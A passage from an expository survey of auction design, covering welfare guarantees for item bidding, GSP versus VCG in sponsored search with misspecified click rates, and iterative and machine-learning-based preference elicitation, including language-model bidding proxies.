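*Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (Feldman, Fu and colleagues, 2012) is the source of the 1/4 figure. A subadditive bidder may have no list of item prices that suits a particular bundle, so the first step of the proof above fails. In the 2012 proof, each bidder instead draws imaginary rivals from the known distributions, works out which bundle they would win against those rivals in an efficient allocation, and considers bidding for that bundle.

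Feldman and colleagues also show that if winners pay their own bids, the guarantee for subadditive bidders rises to 1/2, without any assumption about overbidding. The survey *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) reports that no family of similarly simple auctions can guarantee more than 1/2 for these bidders.

### The assumption that nobody overbids

Without a limit on overbidding, second-price auctions have no welfare guarantee even for one item, because a bid far above the bidder's own value can deter a rival who values the item far more. With one item, such a bid is never better than a truthful one, but with several items overbidding can be reasonable, though risky. Suppose a bidder values A and B at 10 each but gains nothing from having a second item. If they bid 10 on each, they gain 1 when the best rival bids are 9 on one item and 11 on the other, whichever item has the lower bid.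 No pair of bids totaling 10 or less, the bidder's value for both items together, wins in both cases. But if both rival bids are 9, the bidder wins both items and loses 8. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* notes that overbidding in separate second-price auctions is not always a dominated strategy.

Feldman and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of the assumption. In the strong form, a bidder's bids on any set of items add up to no more than the set's value. In the weak form, a bidder's bids on the items it wins must, on average, add up to no more than the value of those items. Their guarantee of 1/4 holds under either form.

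The evidence for such restraint is poor. Feldman and Shabtai cite laboratory studies of second-price auctions in which people persistently bid above their values, even with experience. *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* shows that a welfare guarantee can weaken gradually, rather than disappear, as bidders take more risk of overpaying. In an auction that charges market-clearing prices to bidders with substitutes valuations, equilibrium welfare is at least 1/(4 + 2*γ*) of the maximum if bidders never risk paying more than 1 + *γ* times the value of what they win. If they risk paying up to twice the value, welfare is still at least one sixth of the maximum.

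The same laboratory studies found little underbidding, and Feldman and Shabtai use this finding to improve the guarantees. In the example with Alice and Bob, Alice underbids when she bids 0 on A. Given that she holds B, adding A would be worth 1 to her, so bidding 1 on A could not hurt her. If submodular bidders avoid such underbids as well as overbids, equilibrium welfare is at least two thirds of the maximum, and no better guarantee is possible. For example, suppose Alice values A at 3 and B at 2, and Bob the reverse. They can each bid 2 on the item they value less and 1 on the other. Each then wins the item they value less, for a total of 4 instead of 6.

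### Complements, correlation and bidders still adjusting

Under the strong form of the assumption, a bidder who wants only a complete set of items could not bid at all, because any positive bid on one item exceeds that item's value alone. If bidder 3 from the three-bidder auction stayed out for this reason, and the only rivals valued A and B at 1 each, total value would be 2 instead of 10. The weak form allows bidders with complements to risk winning only part of a set, but equilibrium welfare can still be as low as order 1/√*m* of the maximum. The guarantees for item-by-item bidding are therefore of little use to an organiser who expects bidders to need whole networks.

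Correlated values can also reduce welfare, even without complements. Feldman and Shabtai's summary of earlier results includes equilibria in which *n* bidders achieve only on the order of 1/*n*^(1/4) of the maximum welfare. *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* attributes this to the restricted bid form, because someone who wants one item must either bid high on several and risk winning more than one, or bid safely and hide how much they want the others. When bidders can report their actual valuations, the bounds in that paper hold for correlated values too.

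All these results assume that bidders have reached an equilibrium. *Best-Response Dynamics in Combinatorial Auctions with Item Bidding* (2016) examines bidders who repeatedly change their bids to the best response to the others' current bids. With two subadditive bidders, welfare can keep returning to little more than 1/log *m* of the maximum, even if neither bidder's total bids ever exceed their value for the full set. Dütting and colleagues add that finding an equilibrium of such an auction may be computationally intractable. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026) analyses the same format for bidders with limited budgets.

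### Expressiveness and the average case

In 2008 Benisch, Sadeh and Sandholm proposed a measure of expressiveness that does not depend on a particular bid language. It draws on computational learning theory and concerns how finely participants can control the outcome through their reports. For example, a bidder with two bids can arrange to receive A when a rival wants B, and B when the rival wants A, but a bidder limited to one bid cannot. According to Dütting and colleagues' summary of the result, the highest welfare a mechanism can achieve rises strictly with its expressiveness.

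This result concerns the best achievable outcome, whereas the price of anarchy concerns the worst equilibrium. Dütting and colleagues object that Benisch, Sadeh and Sandholm largely leave aside the bad equilibria that a more expressive mechanism can have. A longer bid form improves the best outcome bidders could reach together, but they may not reach it.

Worst-case ratios can also greatly overstate the loss in ordinary cases. Suppose a seller offers two items to two bidders, but only as a pair. Each bidder's value for each item is independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the pair is worth the sum. The worst ratio for a lot of two items is 2, so selling only the pair could lose half the possible welfare. On average, selling the items separately yields welfare of 4/3 and selling the pair yields 37/30, a loss of only 7.5%. The loss approaches half only when each bidder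 wants a different item and has almost no use for the other.

An organiser with records of earlier auctions can make the same comparison using past bids instead of an assumed distribution. The records are most informative if bidders in those auctions had reason to report their values honestly and could bid on the bundles they wanted. Bids from auctions that sold each item separately, for instance, do not show how much more a pair was worth than its parts.

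## Advertising auctions: one number per bidder

*Simplified Mechanisms with Applications to Sponsored Search and Package Auctions* (Milgrom, 2007) describes how search engines auction the advertising positions beside their results. Each advertiser names a single price, which the search engine uses to allocate eight or more positions on a page. An advertiser wants only one position, so a full report would need only one price per position. Search engines still ask for a single price, and calculate the advertiser's offer for each position from estimates of how many clicks it attracts.

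### The payment rules

The search engine assigns each position *j* an assumed click rate *α*ⱼ, with *α*₁ = 1 for the top position. It treats a bid of *b* per click as an offer of *α*ⱼ*b* for position *j*. The highest bidder gets the top position, the next-highest gets the second, and so on down to position *k*. *Non-Truthful Position Auctions Are More Robust to Misspecification* (Dütting, Fischer and Parkes, 2016) compares the three payment rules in the table, where *b*ⱼ is the bid of the advertiser in position *j*. The last column shows the payments when three advertisers bid 10, 8 and 0 for two positions with assumed rates of 1 and 0.5.

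| Rule | Payment for position *j* | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | (*α*ⱼ − *α*ⱼ₊₁)*b*ⱼ₊₁ + (*α*ⱼ₊₁ − *α*ⱼ₊₂)*b*ⱼ₊₂ + … + *α*ₖ*b*ₖ₊₁ | 4 and 0 |
| Generalised second-price (GSP) | *α*ⱼ*b*ⱼ₊₁ | 8 and 0 |
| Generalised first-price | *α*ⱼ*b*ⱼ | 10 and 4 |

If an advertiser left, everyone below would move up one position, and the advertiser's VCG payment is the sum of what they would gain. The generalized second-price (GSP) auction instead charges the advertiser the next-highest bid for each click.

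If the assumed rates are correct and the bids are honest, the top advertiser keeps 10 − 4 = 6 under VCG, more than the 5 it would get from the second position. Under GSP it keeps only 2, and would do better to bid below 8 and take the second position for free. GSP is therefore not truthful even when the rates are correct.

GSP can still reach the VCG outcome in equilibrium. If the second advertiser bids 4 instead of 8, the top advertiser pays 4, and neither wants to swap positions. *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014) considers equilibria in which no advertiser would prefer another's position at the price its holder pays. These equilibria are efficient, and the one with the lowest revenue brings in as much as VCG.

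### When the assumed rates are wrong

Suppose the search engine assumes rates of 1 and 0.5 for the two positions, but the second position is really worth 0.9 times as much as the first. If the three advertisers bid their true values of 10, 8 and 0, the top advertiser still pays 4 under VCG and keeps 6. If it bid 7 instead, it would get the second position for free and keep 9, so bidding truthfully is no longer its best response.

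If advertisers could price each position separately, the top advertiser would pay only 0.8, because its presence reduces the second advertiser's value from 8 to 7.2. The top advertiser would keep 9.2 and have no reason to move down. The one-number form causes the problem because it cannot record that the positions are worth 10 and 9 to this advertiser.

Small errors in the assumed rate do less damage. If the search engine assumed a rate of 0.88 instead of 0.9, a bid of 10 would understate the second position's value by 0.2. The earlier limit on gains from an inexact report implies that the advertiser could then gain at most 0.4 by changing its bid.

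Varian and Harris point out that a search engine can charge VCG prices without estimating click rates. It charges the top advertiser the second-highest bid for each click on the top position, and pays that advertiser back for each click on a lower position. The payment per click is the difference between the bid of the advertiser in that position and the next bid down. If the second-highest bid is 8 and the two positions receive 100 and 90 clicks, the top advertiser pays 100 × 8 = 800 and gets back 90 × 8 = 720. The net charge of 80 is 0.8 per click on the top position, as in the full VCG auction.

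This method requires every click to be worth the same. Milgrom considers a search engine with two kinds of users, possible buyers and the merely curious. For example, the top position might get 100 clicks, 40 of them from possible buyers, and the second position 50 clicks, 36 of them from possible buyers. The search engine sees a ratio of 0.5 between the two positions' total clicks, while the advertisers, who observe their own sales, see a ratio of 0.9 between the clicks from possible buyers. Dütting and colleagues add that advertisers may not trust the search engine enough to share their sales data. Varian and Harris, who both worked at Google, however, consider a constant value per visitor a good approximation in practice.

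### Equilibria in which nobody pays

A longer bid form with a separate price for each position would remove this error, but it could also leave the search engine with no revenue. For example, with the same three advertisers and true rates of 1 and 0.9, suppose the first advertiser offers 10 for the top position and nothing for the second position, while the second advertiser offers nothing for the top position and 7.2 for the second position.

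Neither advertiser bids a positive amount for the other's position, so VCG and GSP both charge nothing. To take the top position, the second advertiser would have to pay 10 for a position it values at 8. The first could take the second position for 7.2, but its gain would fall from 10 to 1.8. The bids are therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the positions go to the right advertisers.

Dütting and colleagues credit Milgrom with showing that both auctions have such an equilibrium whatever the advertisers' values. If submitting a positive bid costs even a little, it is the only equilibrium, because losing bids set the prices and nobody will pay to submit a bid that loses.

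When each advertiser submits only one number, nobody can bid for the second position alone. A positive bid for it is also a positive bid for the top position, so the top advertiser has to pay something. This is why one-number bids eliminate the lowest-revenue equilibria in Milgrom's result. The restriction is also tight, meaning that it adds no new equilibria.

Revenue can still be very low. If the correct rates are 1 and 0.5, and the first advertiser bids 10 while the second bids 0.01, the first pays 0.005 under VCG or 0.01 under GSP, compared with 4 in the truthful VCG outcome. The second gets 4 from its free position and would get at most 3 by outbidding the first, so these bids are an equilibrium.

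A common argument against such equilibria is that the second advertiser would rather have the top position at its current price, and could raise its bid to make the first pay more, at no risk to itself. Dütting and colleagues reply that it may prefer to keep prices low in the long run. Both the zero-revenue equilibria and this argument assume that advertisers know a lot about each other's values. That is more plausible in search advertising than in most auctions, since advertisers can see statistics about others' bids and adjust their own.

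### Keeping the VCG outcome when the rates are unknown

Dütting and colleagues (2011) ask which one-number auctions still have an equilibrium with the VCG outcome when the search engine does not know the true rates. VCG with assumed rates does not always have such an equilibrium. GSP has one exactly when the VCG price of each position, divided by the position's assumed rate, decreases from each position to the next.

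Suppose the third advertiser values a click at 6 instead of 0, and the true rates are 1 and 0.9. The VCG prices are then 6.2 for the top position and 5.4 for the second. With assumed rates of 1 and 0.5, GSP would charge those prices only if the second advertiser bid 6.2 and the third bid 10.8, but the third would then outrank the second.

The solution is to assume a rate of 1 for every position. The second advertiser can then bid 6.2 and the third 5.4, which produces the right prices and order. Each bid is now in effect an offer for a position instead of a click. Since VCG prices always fall from one position to the next, this version of GSP has an equilibrium with the VCG outcome whatever the true rates are, which no other choice of assumed rates guarantees.

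Every efficient equilibrium of this auction also brings in at least half of what VCG would collect from all positions below the top one. This guarantee does not cover the top position, so revenue can still be close to zero when most of VCG's revenue would come from there.

Dütting and colleagues prove that no simplified VCG auction can match this. If such an auction has an equilibrium with the VCG outcome for every possible set of true rates, it also has an efficient equilibrium with revenue arbitrarily close to zero. To have the first kind of equilibrium for every set of rates, the bidding form must let an advertiser offer almost the same amount for its own position as for any higher one, and much less for the lower ones. If everyone submits such a report, nobody appears to gain much from moving up, so VCG prices are close to zero.

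But advertisers have to find the good equilibrium themselves. The second advertiser bids 6.2 only if it knows the others' values and the true rates. In a VCG auction with correct rates, it could bid 8 without knowing either.

### How large an error each auction tolerates

The 2016 paper examines how wrong the assumed rates can be, for given true rates, before an auction has no efficient equilibrium. It assumes that all advertisers agree on the true rates and know them.

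If advertisers also know each other's values, GSP has an efficient equilibrium whenever VCG does. The proof has three steps.

1. Start from an efficient equilibrium of VCG with the assumed rates. Raising every bid below the top one as far as possible, while keeping the equilibrium efficient, gives bids at which no advertiser would prefer another's position at its current price.
2. Divide the payment for each position by its assumed rate, and let the advertiser one place below bid the result. GSP then produces the same order and the same payments.
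3. Whether advertisers prefer each other's positions depends only on the positions and payments. They are still content under GSP, where moving to another position costs at least its current price. The new bids are therefore an equilibrium.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose three advertisers with values of 10, 8 and 6 compete for three positions with true rates of 1, 0.8 and 0.3, but the search engine assumes a rate of 0.65 for the second position. Under VCG, the second advertiser's bid adds 0.35 times its amount both to the price of the top position and to what the third advertiser would pay to move up. This addition must be at most 2 to keep the first advertiser from moving down and at least 3 to keep the third from moving up, so no bid satisfies both conditions.

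Under GSP, bids of 10, 5 and 4.8 form an efficient equilibrium for the same advertisers. The second advertiser's bid of 5 is low enough to keep the first in place, and 0.65 × 5 = 3.25 is enough to deter the third. GSP has an efficient equilibrium in this example if the assumed rate is at least 0.6, while VCG requires at least 0.72. Underestimating the rate can therefore rule out an efficient equilibrium, and with a fourth advertiser, overestimating it can too.

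If advertisers know only the distribution of each other's values, the paper compares VCG with the first-price rule. It assumes that values are independent and come from the same distribution. Let *A*(*v*) be the average payment that an efficient equilibrium must collect from an advertiser with value *v*, and *B*(*v*) the average number of clicks the search engine expects that advertiser to receive. The equilibrium bids must then be

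*A*(*v*) / *B*(*v*) under the first-price rule and *A*′(*v*) / *B*′(*v*) under VCG.

An efficient equilibrium exists only if the bids rise with *v*, so that advertisers with higher values get higher positions. Dütting and colleagues use the relationship between these two formulas to prove that whenever the first-price bids stop rising, the VCG bids do too.

Their example has two positions, three advertisers and values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the second position's true rate is 0.8 and the search engine assumes 0.6, an advertiser with value 0.8 would bid 0.58 under VCG but one with value 1 would bid only 0.50, so they would be ranked in the wrong order. In a first-price auction the same advertisers would bid 0.37 and 0.40, which ranks them correctly.

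| True rate of second position | Lowest assumed rate that works under VCG | Lowest that works under the first-price rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.947 | 0.857 |

An error of less than 0.01 can therefore remove VCG's efficient equilibrium. This result is only about whether such an equilibrium exists, and it does not imply that a tiny error greatly reduces welfare or makes an honest advertiser lose much.

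No single alternative beats VCG both when advertisers know each other's values and when they know only the distributions of those values. Even with correct rates, GSP may have no efficient equilibrium when advertisers know only the distributions, and the first-price rule may have no equilibrium in fixed bids when they know the values. VCG with correct rates has an efficient equilibrium in both settings.

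### Why Google kept GSP, then used VCG elsewhere

Google introduced GSP in February 2002. A few months later its main designer, the engineer Eric Veach, devised a truthful auction, which Varian recognised as VCG. Varian and Harris write that Google did not adopt it that summer because the existing auction was growing fast and took up the engineers' time, VCG was harder to explain, and advertisers would have had to raise their bids.

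The last reason was the risk of losing revenue. In the first example with correct rates, the second advertiser bids 4 under GSP, so the first pays 4. If Google had switched to VCG and that bid had stayed the same, the first advertiser's payment would have fallen to 2.

In 2012, Google introduced a version of VCG for contextual ads, which it matches to the text of other websites. By then it was choosing the number and size of the ads as well as their order. One highly relevant ad could attract more clicks if Google enlarged it and showed it alone, and VCG could price this by charging the advertiser for the loss to those it displaced. Contextual ads also competed in exchanges that ran ordinary second-price auctions, where bids made for GSP would have been too low.

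Truthful bids also remain suitable when the page layout changes, because an advertiser's value per click generally does not depend on the layout. The best GSP bid varies with the layout, which the advertiser cannot predict, since click rates differ more between positions in a vertical list than in a horizontal one. Varian and Harris report that the finished system had too many special cases to be a pure VCG auction, but that it was reasonably close and seemed to work well.

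They also favour VCG for broad match, where one bid covers many different searches. They argue that under VCG an advertiser can bid its average value, whereas GSP works well only if the advertisers rank in the same order in every search. But the average is a safe bid only if a click's value is unrelated to the competition for it. Suppose an advertiser values clicks from two equally common searches at 10 and 6, and the best rival bids for a single position are 9 and 7. A bid of 8 loses the first search and wins the second at a loss of 1, so the advertiser would do better not to bid.

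### Practice in 2025 and 2026

In 2014, Google stopped letting advertisers opt out of expanded matching, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the government's monopoly case against Google. The change brought more bidders into each auction and raised prices. The court declined to restore the opt-out, partly because a Google executive testified that software that sets bids for advertisers had made it largely unnecessary.

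The court also found that Google had for years raised the prices of text ads by adjusting its auctions in ways advertisers did not notice. A search engine can do this without changing its payment rule. In the example with values of 10, 8 and 0, lowering the second position's assumed rate from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the top advertiser's VCG payment from 0.8 to 4, even if all bids stay the same.

Google must now disclose material changes to its text ad auctions. The court issued its final judgment on 5 December 2025, and the remedies last six years (Badini, *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*). The plaintiffs and a technical committee decide which changes Google must report. The court appointed the committee's three standing members in January 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). Advertisers should learn of large changes, but Google can still keep trade secrets about the auction.

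Facebook was using VCG by 2014. Its ads come in different formats and can appear in many places in or beside the feed, so it was not selling a ranked list of positions. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* reports that Meta combines an advertiser's bid, the likelihood that the user will engage with the ad, and the ad's quality into one score. The article describes how Meta picks the winner, but does not establish that Meta still charges VCG payments. Meta's *Bidding* (2025), a guide for advertisers, also covers budgets and the pace of spending, which the one-number model leaves out.

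The predictions behind these auctions are still changing. Meta (2026) reports that a ranking model it launched on Instagram in late 2025 raised click rates by 5% and conversions, such as purchases, by 3% among targeted users. Gains of that size suggest that the earlier predictions could be improved, but the gains do not measure the error in any assumed rate.

*MIRT* (Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues, 2026), written partly by Meta employees, studies feeds in which an ad's click rate depends on the posts around it. An ad for outdoor equipment may get many clicks just below a friend's hiking post. If a higher bid moves it up the feed and away from that post, it may get fewer clicks, so the advertiser has a reason to bid less than its value. In the paper's experiments with earlier learned systems, advertisers could gain more than 10% by misreporting.

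A full VCG auction would have to compare every possible feed. With 10 ads and 20 posts available, there are over 20 trillion ways to choose and order 2 ads and 8 posts. Elahi and colleagues instead train a neural network to propose a short list of feeds without seeing the bids, and the auction runs VCG on that list alone. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy because the list doesn't depend on the bids.

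The system achieved higher welfare than the earlier ones in simulations, but these do not show how it would perform on a live platform. Truthfulness is guaranteed only if the predicted click rates are correct. If an ad would get more clicks in another feed than the system predicts, the advertiser may gain by misreporting its value per click.

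## Collecting bids in rounds instead of all at once

An organiser who asks questions in rounds does not need a bid form that can hold a whole valuation. In the three-bidder auction, full reports contain nine numbers, but the organiser needs only three of them exactly to work out the outcome and the payments: bidder 1's value of 6 for A, bidder 2's value of 5 for B, and bidder 3's value of 10 for the pair. Rough upper limits are enough for the other six.

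Organisers mostly use two kinds of question. In a value query, the organiser names a bundle and asks what it is worth to the bidder. In a demand query, the organiser names prices and asks which bundle the bidder would buy at them. If the organiser quotes 5 for A and 4 for B, bidder 1 asks for A alone and gains 1. This answer limits several of the bidder's values at once, without revealing any of them exactly. For example, it implies that adding B to A is worth at most 4 to bidder 1.

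Calculating VCG payments requires more information than finding the best allocation. The organiser needs to know only that bidder 3 values the pair at less than 11 to see that splitting the items is better than selling bidder 3 the pair. But to charge bidders 1 and 2, the organiser must know that bidder 3's value is exactly 10, because bidder 3 would win if either of them were absent. An auction that stops as soon as it finds the best allocation may therefore stop too early to calculate the payments.

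### An iterative VCG auction, step by step

In *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming*, Lahaie and Lubin (2026) design an auction that collects the missing information while quoting each bidder a single list of prices. They start from a linear program whose solution gives market-clearing prices, copy it for every group of bidders that leaves one out, and combine the copies into one program. Each step in solving the combined program corresponds to a round of bidding.

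Suppose a seller has two identical licences, and three bidders have these values.

| | First licence | Second licence |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 8 | 5 |
| Bob | 7 | 3 |
| Carol | 4 | 1 |

The organiser keeps a unit price for each of four groups: all three bidders, and the three pairs left when one bidder is absent. Each unit price starts at 0 and rises by 1 after every round in which the group's members together want more than two licences, counting the smallest quantity each would be happy with. Once the group wants no more than two, its unit price stops rising.

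| Highest unit price | Alice wants | Bob wants | Carol wants | Groups that want too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | all four |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 | all four |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | all four |
| 3 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 | all except Bob and Carol |
| 4 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | all three bidders; Alice and Bob |
| 5 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | none |

At a price of 3, Bob and Carol would each be willing to take one licence if Alice were absent. To keep this true while the other prices rise, the organiser adds a fixed charge to the stopped group's prices. After each round, a bidder's fixed charge rises by the smallest quantity that bidder wants. In the next round, Bob's price in the stopped group is 3 per licence plus a fixed charge of 1, while his price in the other groups is 4 per licence. The organiser quotes him the lower total for each quantity, which is 4 for one licence and 7 for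 two. Bob is still indifferent between one and two.

The auction ends with these quotes.

| | One licence | Two licences |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 10 |
| Bob | 5 | 8 |
| Carol | 4 | 7 |

Alice and Bob win one licence each. Each pays the most revenue the others could bring in at the quoted prices if that winner were absent, minus what the others bring in at the chosen allocation, rather than these prices. Without Alice, the best sale is one licence each to Bob and Carol for 9. Bob's licence accounts for 5 of the chosen allocation, so Alice pays 9 − 5 = 4. Without Bob, the best sale is both licences to Alice for 10. Her licence accounts for 5 of the chosen allocation, so Bob pays 10 − 5 = 5, and these two amounts are the pivot payments.

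The calculation works because the final prices clear the market for every group at once. Economists call such prices universal competitive equilibrium prices.

1. At these prices, each remaining bidder is equally happy with what they win in the actual allocation and with what they would win if Alice were absent.
2. The difference between a bidder's values for those two quantities therefore equals the difference between their prices. Carol would go from no licence to one, which costs 4 and is worth 4 to her.
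3. Adding up these differences over everyone except Alice gives the value the others lose because of her, which is her pivot payment.

The organiser never learns that the first licence is worth 8 to Alice or 7 to Bob. If both winners paid the final unit price of 5, Alice could ask for only one licence from the start. The auction would then end at 4, and she would save 1.

Earlier iterative VCG auctions ran a separate set of prices for each group of bidders, so bidders had to answer questions that could affect only someone else's payment and had no reason to answer them carefully. Lahaie and Lubin instead used a single list of prices. They tested it on a simulated auction of 5,000 loans of £1 million to eight bidders, built from summary statistics on the Bank of England's auctions. With rising prices, their auction took no more rounds or questions than one that finds only market-clearing prices,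 while separate auctions for each group needed about five times as many questions. With falling prices, the median run took 11% more rounds than the market-clearing auction.

The short price lists depend on each extra licence being worth no more than the one before. When different items are complements, the communication required is still exponential in the worst case.

### What bidders must do, and why honesty is not dominant

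The calculation produces VCG payments only if every bidder answers every demand query truthfully. A bidder who is indifferent between several quantities at the quoted price must report both the smallest and the largest. Bidders must also keep answering after their own result seems settled, because their answers may determine what a rival pays.

If the others answer truthfully, a bidder who imitates a false valuation gets what they would have got by reporting that valuation in a sealed VCG auction. Truthful answers are therefore at least as good as imitating any other valuation. A bidder might also give answers that fit no valuation, such as refusing a licence at 3 and asking for it at 4. Lahaie and Lubin propose excluding such answers with activity rules, which require each answer to be consistent with the earlier ones.

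Even if every bidder's answers are consistent, honesty is not a dominant strategy, because a bidder can choose which valuation to imitate after seeing what others do. Suppose Carol answers honestly if Alice asks for two licences in the first round. If Alice asks for only one, Carol answers from then on as though each licence were worth 1 to her. Either way, Carol's answers fit some valuation. Alice pays 4 if she is honest. If she asks for one licence throughout, only Bob competes with her for it, and she pays 3. Honest answers are therefore only an ex post equilibrium.

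### Letting a model choose the questions

When there are too many bundles for an exact procedure, an organiser can limit the number of questions and try to ask the most useful ones. Brero, Lubin and Seuken (2019), in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, do this with value queries. Their auction starts with a few random bundles and then repeats three steps.

1. It fits a statistical model to each bidder's answers, to predict their values for all other bundles. If a bidder values A at 1 and the pair at 10, the simplest such model predicts 9 for B.
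2. It finds the allocation with the highest total predicted value.
3. It asks each bidder for their actual value for the bundle they would win in that allocation.

The auction also repeats these steps without one bidder to find the values that determine that bidder's payment. The final allocation and payments use only the values bidders reported, not predicted values.

Brero and colleagues compared this auction with the combinatorial clock auction, which is common in spectrum sales and combines demand queries at rising prices with a final round of package bids. In a simulated sale of 98 licences to ten bidders, their auction achieved 96.4% of the maximum welfare with 500 queries, compared with 94.2% for the clock auction. The clock auction did slightly better in a smaller test where the licences' values interacted in more complicated ways.

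Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024), in *Prices, Bids, Values*, show that neither value queries nor demand queries are enough alone. Random value queries at the start tend to concern bundles nobody wants, and demand queries with one price per item can miss bundles that matter. Suppose ten identical licences are for sale. One bidder values all ten at 100, nine at 89 and fewer at nothing, while a rival values a single licence at 100 and has no use for more. The first bidder asks for all ten at any price below 10 per licence and for none above it, and never asks for nine. The organiser therefore finds two allocations worth 100 but misses the one worth 189, in which the first bidder gets nine licences and the rival gets one. One value query about nine licences would reveal it. Soumalias and colleagues prove that in some auctions, no number of demand queries with one price per item can achieve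 much more than half the maximum welfare.

The hybrid auction uses 40 demand queries and then up to 60 value queries. Switching can make the allocation worse, because a demand query gives only a lower limit on a bidder's value. If a bidder who values A at 10 asked for it at a price of 3, the organiser knows only that A is worth at least 3 to them. A value query might then show that a rival who had been asking for something else values A at 4, and the organiser would wrongly move A to the rival. To prevent this, the first value query asks each bidder how much they value the bundle they would win at that point. Without this query, welfare in the most realistic simulation fell by 7.3 percentage points at the switch and took 20 more value queries to recover.

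The table gives the average welfare loss, as a percentage of maximum welfare, with a limit of 100 queries per bidder. BOCA, an earlier machine-learning auction, uses only value queries. *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2023) introduced ML-CCA, which uses only demand queries, at prices chosen with the help of a model.

| Simulated market | Hybrid | BOCA | ML-CCA | Clock auction |
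|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergies | 0.00 | not given | 1.77 | 9.60 |
| Local synergies | 0.04 | 0.39 | 8.36 | 17.44 |
| Single region | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Many regions | 4.81 | 7.77 | 6.94 | 7.53 |

The last market is modeled on Canada's 2014 spectrum auction, which raised more than $5 billion, so a difference of two percentage points could be worth over $100 million. But people may not answer every question correctly, as the simulated bidders do. Brero and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which bidders facing demand queries considered only a few bundles they had picked in advance, which reduced welfare by between 4% and 11%.

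### Proved and argued incentives

Learned auctions give bidders less reason to answer honestly, even when they charge VCG payments. Each bidder's payment depends on the best total value the others could get without that bidder, which the organiser calculates from the others' answers. But a bidder's own answers can influence which questions the others get. A bidder might therefore pay less by steering the questions away from a bundle that a rival would have won if that bidder were absent.

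Brero and colleagues argue that such manipulation would be hard because many of the questions come from runs that leave out the bidder's own model, and they support this with simulations. They also let bidders volunteer values for bundles the auction has not asked about, so a bidder who thinks the auction is overlooking a good allocation can point it out by reporting truthfully.

When a VCG auction collects bids in rounds, honesty is an ex post equilibrium if two assumptions hold. The first is that, when the others are truthful, a bidder's answers do not affect the highest total value the others could get without that bidder, as calculated from their reports. The bidder can then gain only by increasing the total value of the outcome. The second is that the auction always finds an efficient allocation when everyone is truthful, so no bidder can increase that total by lying.

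Soumalias and colleagues extend both results to the value queries in their hybrid auction. For the demand queries, they argue that activity rules give bidders good incentives. Their auction found an efficient allocation in all 50 test runs for two of the markets and in 49 of 50 for a third, so the second assumption is plausible in those markets. The assumption is false in the Canadian simulation, where the average efficiency loss was 4.81%, so the equilibrium result does not apply to that market, which is the one that most resembles a real spectrum sale.

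### Answers in plain language

Bidders may find it easier to describe what they want than to price many bundles. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) gives each bidder a language model proxy that talks to the bidder and submits XOR bids for them.

The baseline is a proxy without a language model. It asks whether the bidder is happy with a proposed bundle at the current prices. If the bidder prefers another bundle, the proxy asks for its value, removes items one at a time as long as the value stays the same, and adds the remaining bundle to the bid. The best language-model proxy starts by asking an open question about what the bidder is looking for. It then uses the conversation to estimate the value of every bundle the bidder has not given a value for, and multiplies each estimate by 0.75 to reduce the risk of overbidding.

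Huang and colleagues tested the proxies with 27 simulated bidders, in groups of three, in three sales of six items each: electronics, jams and chutneys, and scooters and bicycles. The baseline needed about ten interactions per bidder to reach 75% of the maximum welfare. A language-model proxy that estimated missing values needed four, and one that also asked an open question needed two. Like the baseline, a hybrid that gradually replaced its estimates with exact answers eventually reached the efficient allocation, but it took about ten more interactions to learn a bidder's valuation exactly.

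GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, played both the proxies and the bidders. Values produced by the same model may be easier for a proxy to guess than a person's. Huang and colleagues checked that a Google model derived similar values from the same descriptions of bidders, but they did not test the proxies on people. The results are also a poor guide to what current models could do.

The paper makes no claim about incentives because it assumes that bidders tell their proxies the truth. Its auction charges bidders the value they bid for a bundle, so they would have a reason to understate their values. VCG payments would remove that reason only if the bids were accurate. If a proxy misunderstands an honest answer, the organiser maximises the wrong total, and the bidder may do better by describing their wishes differently.

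### Comparisons instead of amounts

Some people can say which of two outcomes they prefer but cannot put a price on either. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, consider households that a grid operator pays to shift their electricity use. A household may not know what a colder living room costs it in dollars, but it can choose between two schedules.

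The operator asks each household *K* such questions. The model assumes that answers are partly random, and that a household prefers schedule *a* to schedule *a*′ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*c*(*a*) − *c*(*a*′))),

where *c* is the household's cost. If *a* is cheaper by $1, the household chooses it 73% of the time, and if *a* is cheaper by $3, 95% of the time. The operator finds the costs that best explain the answers, and calculates the VCG outcome and payments from them.

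Landolt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a household can gain at most *ε* by answering strategically, an honest household loses at most *ε* by taking part, and the total cost for *N* honest households exceeds the minimum by roughly *N* times *ε*. Apart from logarithmic factors, *ε* is proportional to *d*/√*K*, where *d* is the number of unknown quantities in each household's cost function, so halving *ε* takes about four times as many questions. If the operator alternates between asking questions and running the scheme, the average gain from misreporting approaches zero over time.

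In a simulation with 1,000 questions per household, a household gained at most $0.03 by overstating or understating its costs under VCG payments. When the operator instead paid households their estimated costs, a household could gain $0.22 by overstating its costs. Few households would answer 1,000 questions, and the gains from strategic answers under VCG were larger when households answered fewer questions.

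The guarantees also require the operator to know how random each household's answers are. A household with twice the costs and correspondingly more random choices would give the same pattern of answers, so the comparisons alone do not reveal costs in dollars. An operator could measure the scale of the costs by attaching different payments to the two schedules and seeing how much money it takes to change a household's choice.

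### Outcomes that some bidders have not thought of

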